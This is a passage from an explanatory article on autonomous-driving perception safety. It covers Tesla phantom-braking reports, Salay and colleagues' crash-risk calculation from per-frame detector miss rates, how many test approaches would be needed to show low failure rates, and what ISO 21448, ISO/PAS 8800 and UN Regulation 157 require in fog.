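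The Teslas in these reports did not come to a complete stop, and their drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. An autonomous car that stopped in its lane would have no one to do that, and in fog the driver behind would have less time to react. The reports therefore support a brief, moderate slowdown as the first response to a doubtful alarm, but they provide little evidence about the harm a full stop could cause.

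Some of Tesla's complaint and field data also matched the timing of its move to cameras alone in 2021. If that change made the system worse at telling real obstacles from shadows, both needless braking and missed vehicles should have increased. The timing is weak evidence, though, because complaints also rose with publicity about the problem. Tesla updated the software in early 2022, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. False alarms can fall because the system discriminates better or just because its threshold for braking is higher. In its July letter, NHTSA therefore asked whether the rate of missed detections had changed with each update since April 2023 that reduced needless braking in poor visibility.

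### From missed frames to a collision

A detector's miss rate per frame doesn't tell engineers how often a car will crash. Manufacturers argue that a car is safe enough in a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found that existing safety cases lacked a step between claims about crash rates and claims about detectors. They filled the gap with hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. The risk from one pattern is then

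P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(errors | scenario) × P(crash | errors and scenario)

Salay and colleagues' example is a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stopped car, with a lidar detector that processes ten frames a second. Using physics and simulation, they found that the shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames, in the worst case, where the moving car accelerates during the interruption. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine misses, as in the scenario described earlier, so they counted a hazard as at least 14 missed frames during the approach, which lasts up to 55 frames. The misses need not be consecutive, so some of these sequences are harmless, but they cautiously assumed that all of them end in a crash.

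If p is the chance of a miss in one frame and misses are independent, the chance of a hazardous sequence is at most

P = Σ (from l = 14 to 55) C(55, l) · p^l · (1 − p)^(55−l)

where C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose which l frames the detector misses. They estimated p from KITTI recordings, separating crowded scenes from the rest, and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval to allow for sampling error:

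| Scenes | Frames tested | Observed miss rate | Upper bound | Chance of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1 in 485 |

Crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of the combined risk, although they make up only about 4% of the total and had a slightly lower observed miss rate. Their estimated risk is high because the small sample leaves a high upper bound on the miss rate. Using the observed rate of 4.5% instead, the chance of a hazardous sequence in a crowded scene would be about 1 in 10 million. Collecting more crowded frames would therefore be the most useful next step, which the overall average miss rate would not have shown.

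The combined bound is about one crash in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assumed junctions 500 metres apart with a stopped car at each, so at 40 km/h the bound allows one crash every 126 hours. The real crash rate should be far lower because their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, but evidence of this kind would not be enough to approve a car.

Assuming that errors are independent, by contrast, understates the risk. The researchers point out that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose the detector never recognises one stopped car in 1,000 because of its shape or surface. The average miss rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the chance of a hazardous sequence rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Errors caused by rain may be closer to independent, so engineers need a different formula for each cause.

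On the foggy motorway, the dangerous sequence is much shorter. If the stopped vehicle becomes detectable at 100 metres, the car has 7 metres to spare, and three missed frames at the start make a collision unavoidable. If misses are independent, the chance of three in a row is about 1 in 3,300 at the ordinary-scene miss rate of 6.7%, and 1 in 37 at the 30% rate used earlier for fog. A monitor that waits for several misses would warn too late, so the monitor has to detect the fog before the stopped vehicle comes into range.

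### How many approaches a test would need

Engineers could avoid the independence assumption between frames by testing whole approaches and counting failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent approaches is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the car must therefore complete about 300,000 independent approaches without a failure. If it fails once, the requirement rises to about 474,000. Only the assumption that misses are independent made it possible to estimate the rate of 1 in 87,000 from 1,479 frames. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 260,000 approaches.

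Suppose a car meets a stopped vehicle in fog once in every 1,000 hours of driving. A thousand test cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take 82 years to collect 300,000 such events. Three million customers' cars, each driving an hour a day, would take 100 days. A large fleet could meet enough of these events, but the manufacturer must also identify and label them, and Tesla told NHTSA that its data had fallen short in this respect. In supervised cars, drivers also prevent many of the crashes, so engineers have to work out what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. A software update can make the earlier count out of date, and several approaches through the same fog bank are not independent events.

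In simulation, engineers can insert missed frames into thousands of approaches and count the crashes, which tests the tracker, the planner and the brakes. But simulation can't show how often a real detector misses a vehicle in fog unless the simulated sensor data closely match data from real fog. Engineers can measure real single-frame miss rates from recorded drives, but only for the conditions in the recordings. The KITTI data that Salay and colleagues used come from clear summer days in a small city, so they provide no evidence about fog. A recording also can't show what would have happened if the monitor had slowed the car, because every frame was captured from the original car's position.

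### What standards and rules require

Under ISO 21448, the safety standard that covers fog, manufacturers should look for hazardous scenarios, reduce the risk from known ones and provide evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this kind of reasoning to AI components, including their training data and the argument that they are safe enough. Neither document sets a maximum detection delay in seconds, so each manufacturer must derive one from a time budget like the one above.

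UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane without constant supervision. It requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its detection range and respond, for example by slowing down or asking the driver to take over. While it waits, the system must keep operating. If the driver has not taken over after ten seconds, it starts a manoeuvre to minimise risk, such as stopping, though a severe failure can justify starting sooner. The United States does not apply this regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own cars, and NHTSA investigates suspected defects afterwards.

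Ten seconds gives a distracted driver a reasonable chance to respond, but a car at 110 km/h travels 306 metres in that time, relying on perception that its monitor has just flagged as doubtful. The regulation allows the system to slow down while it waits for the driver, and in fog the car would have to start slowing at once.
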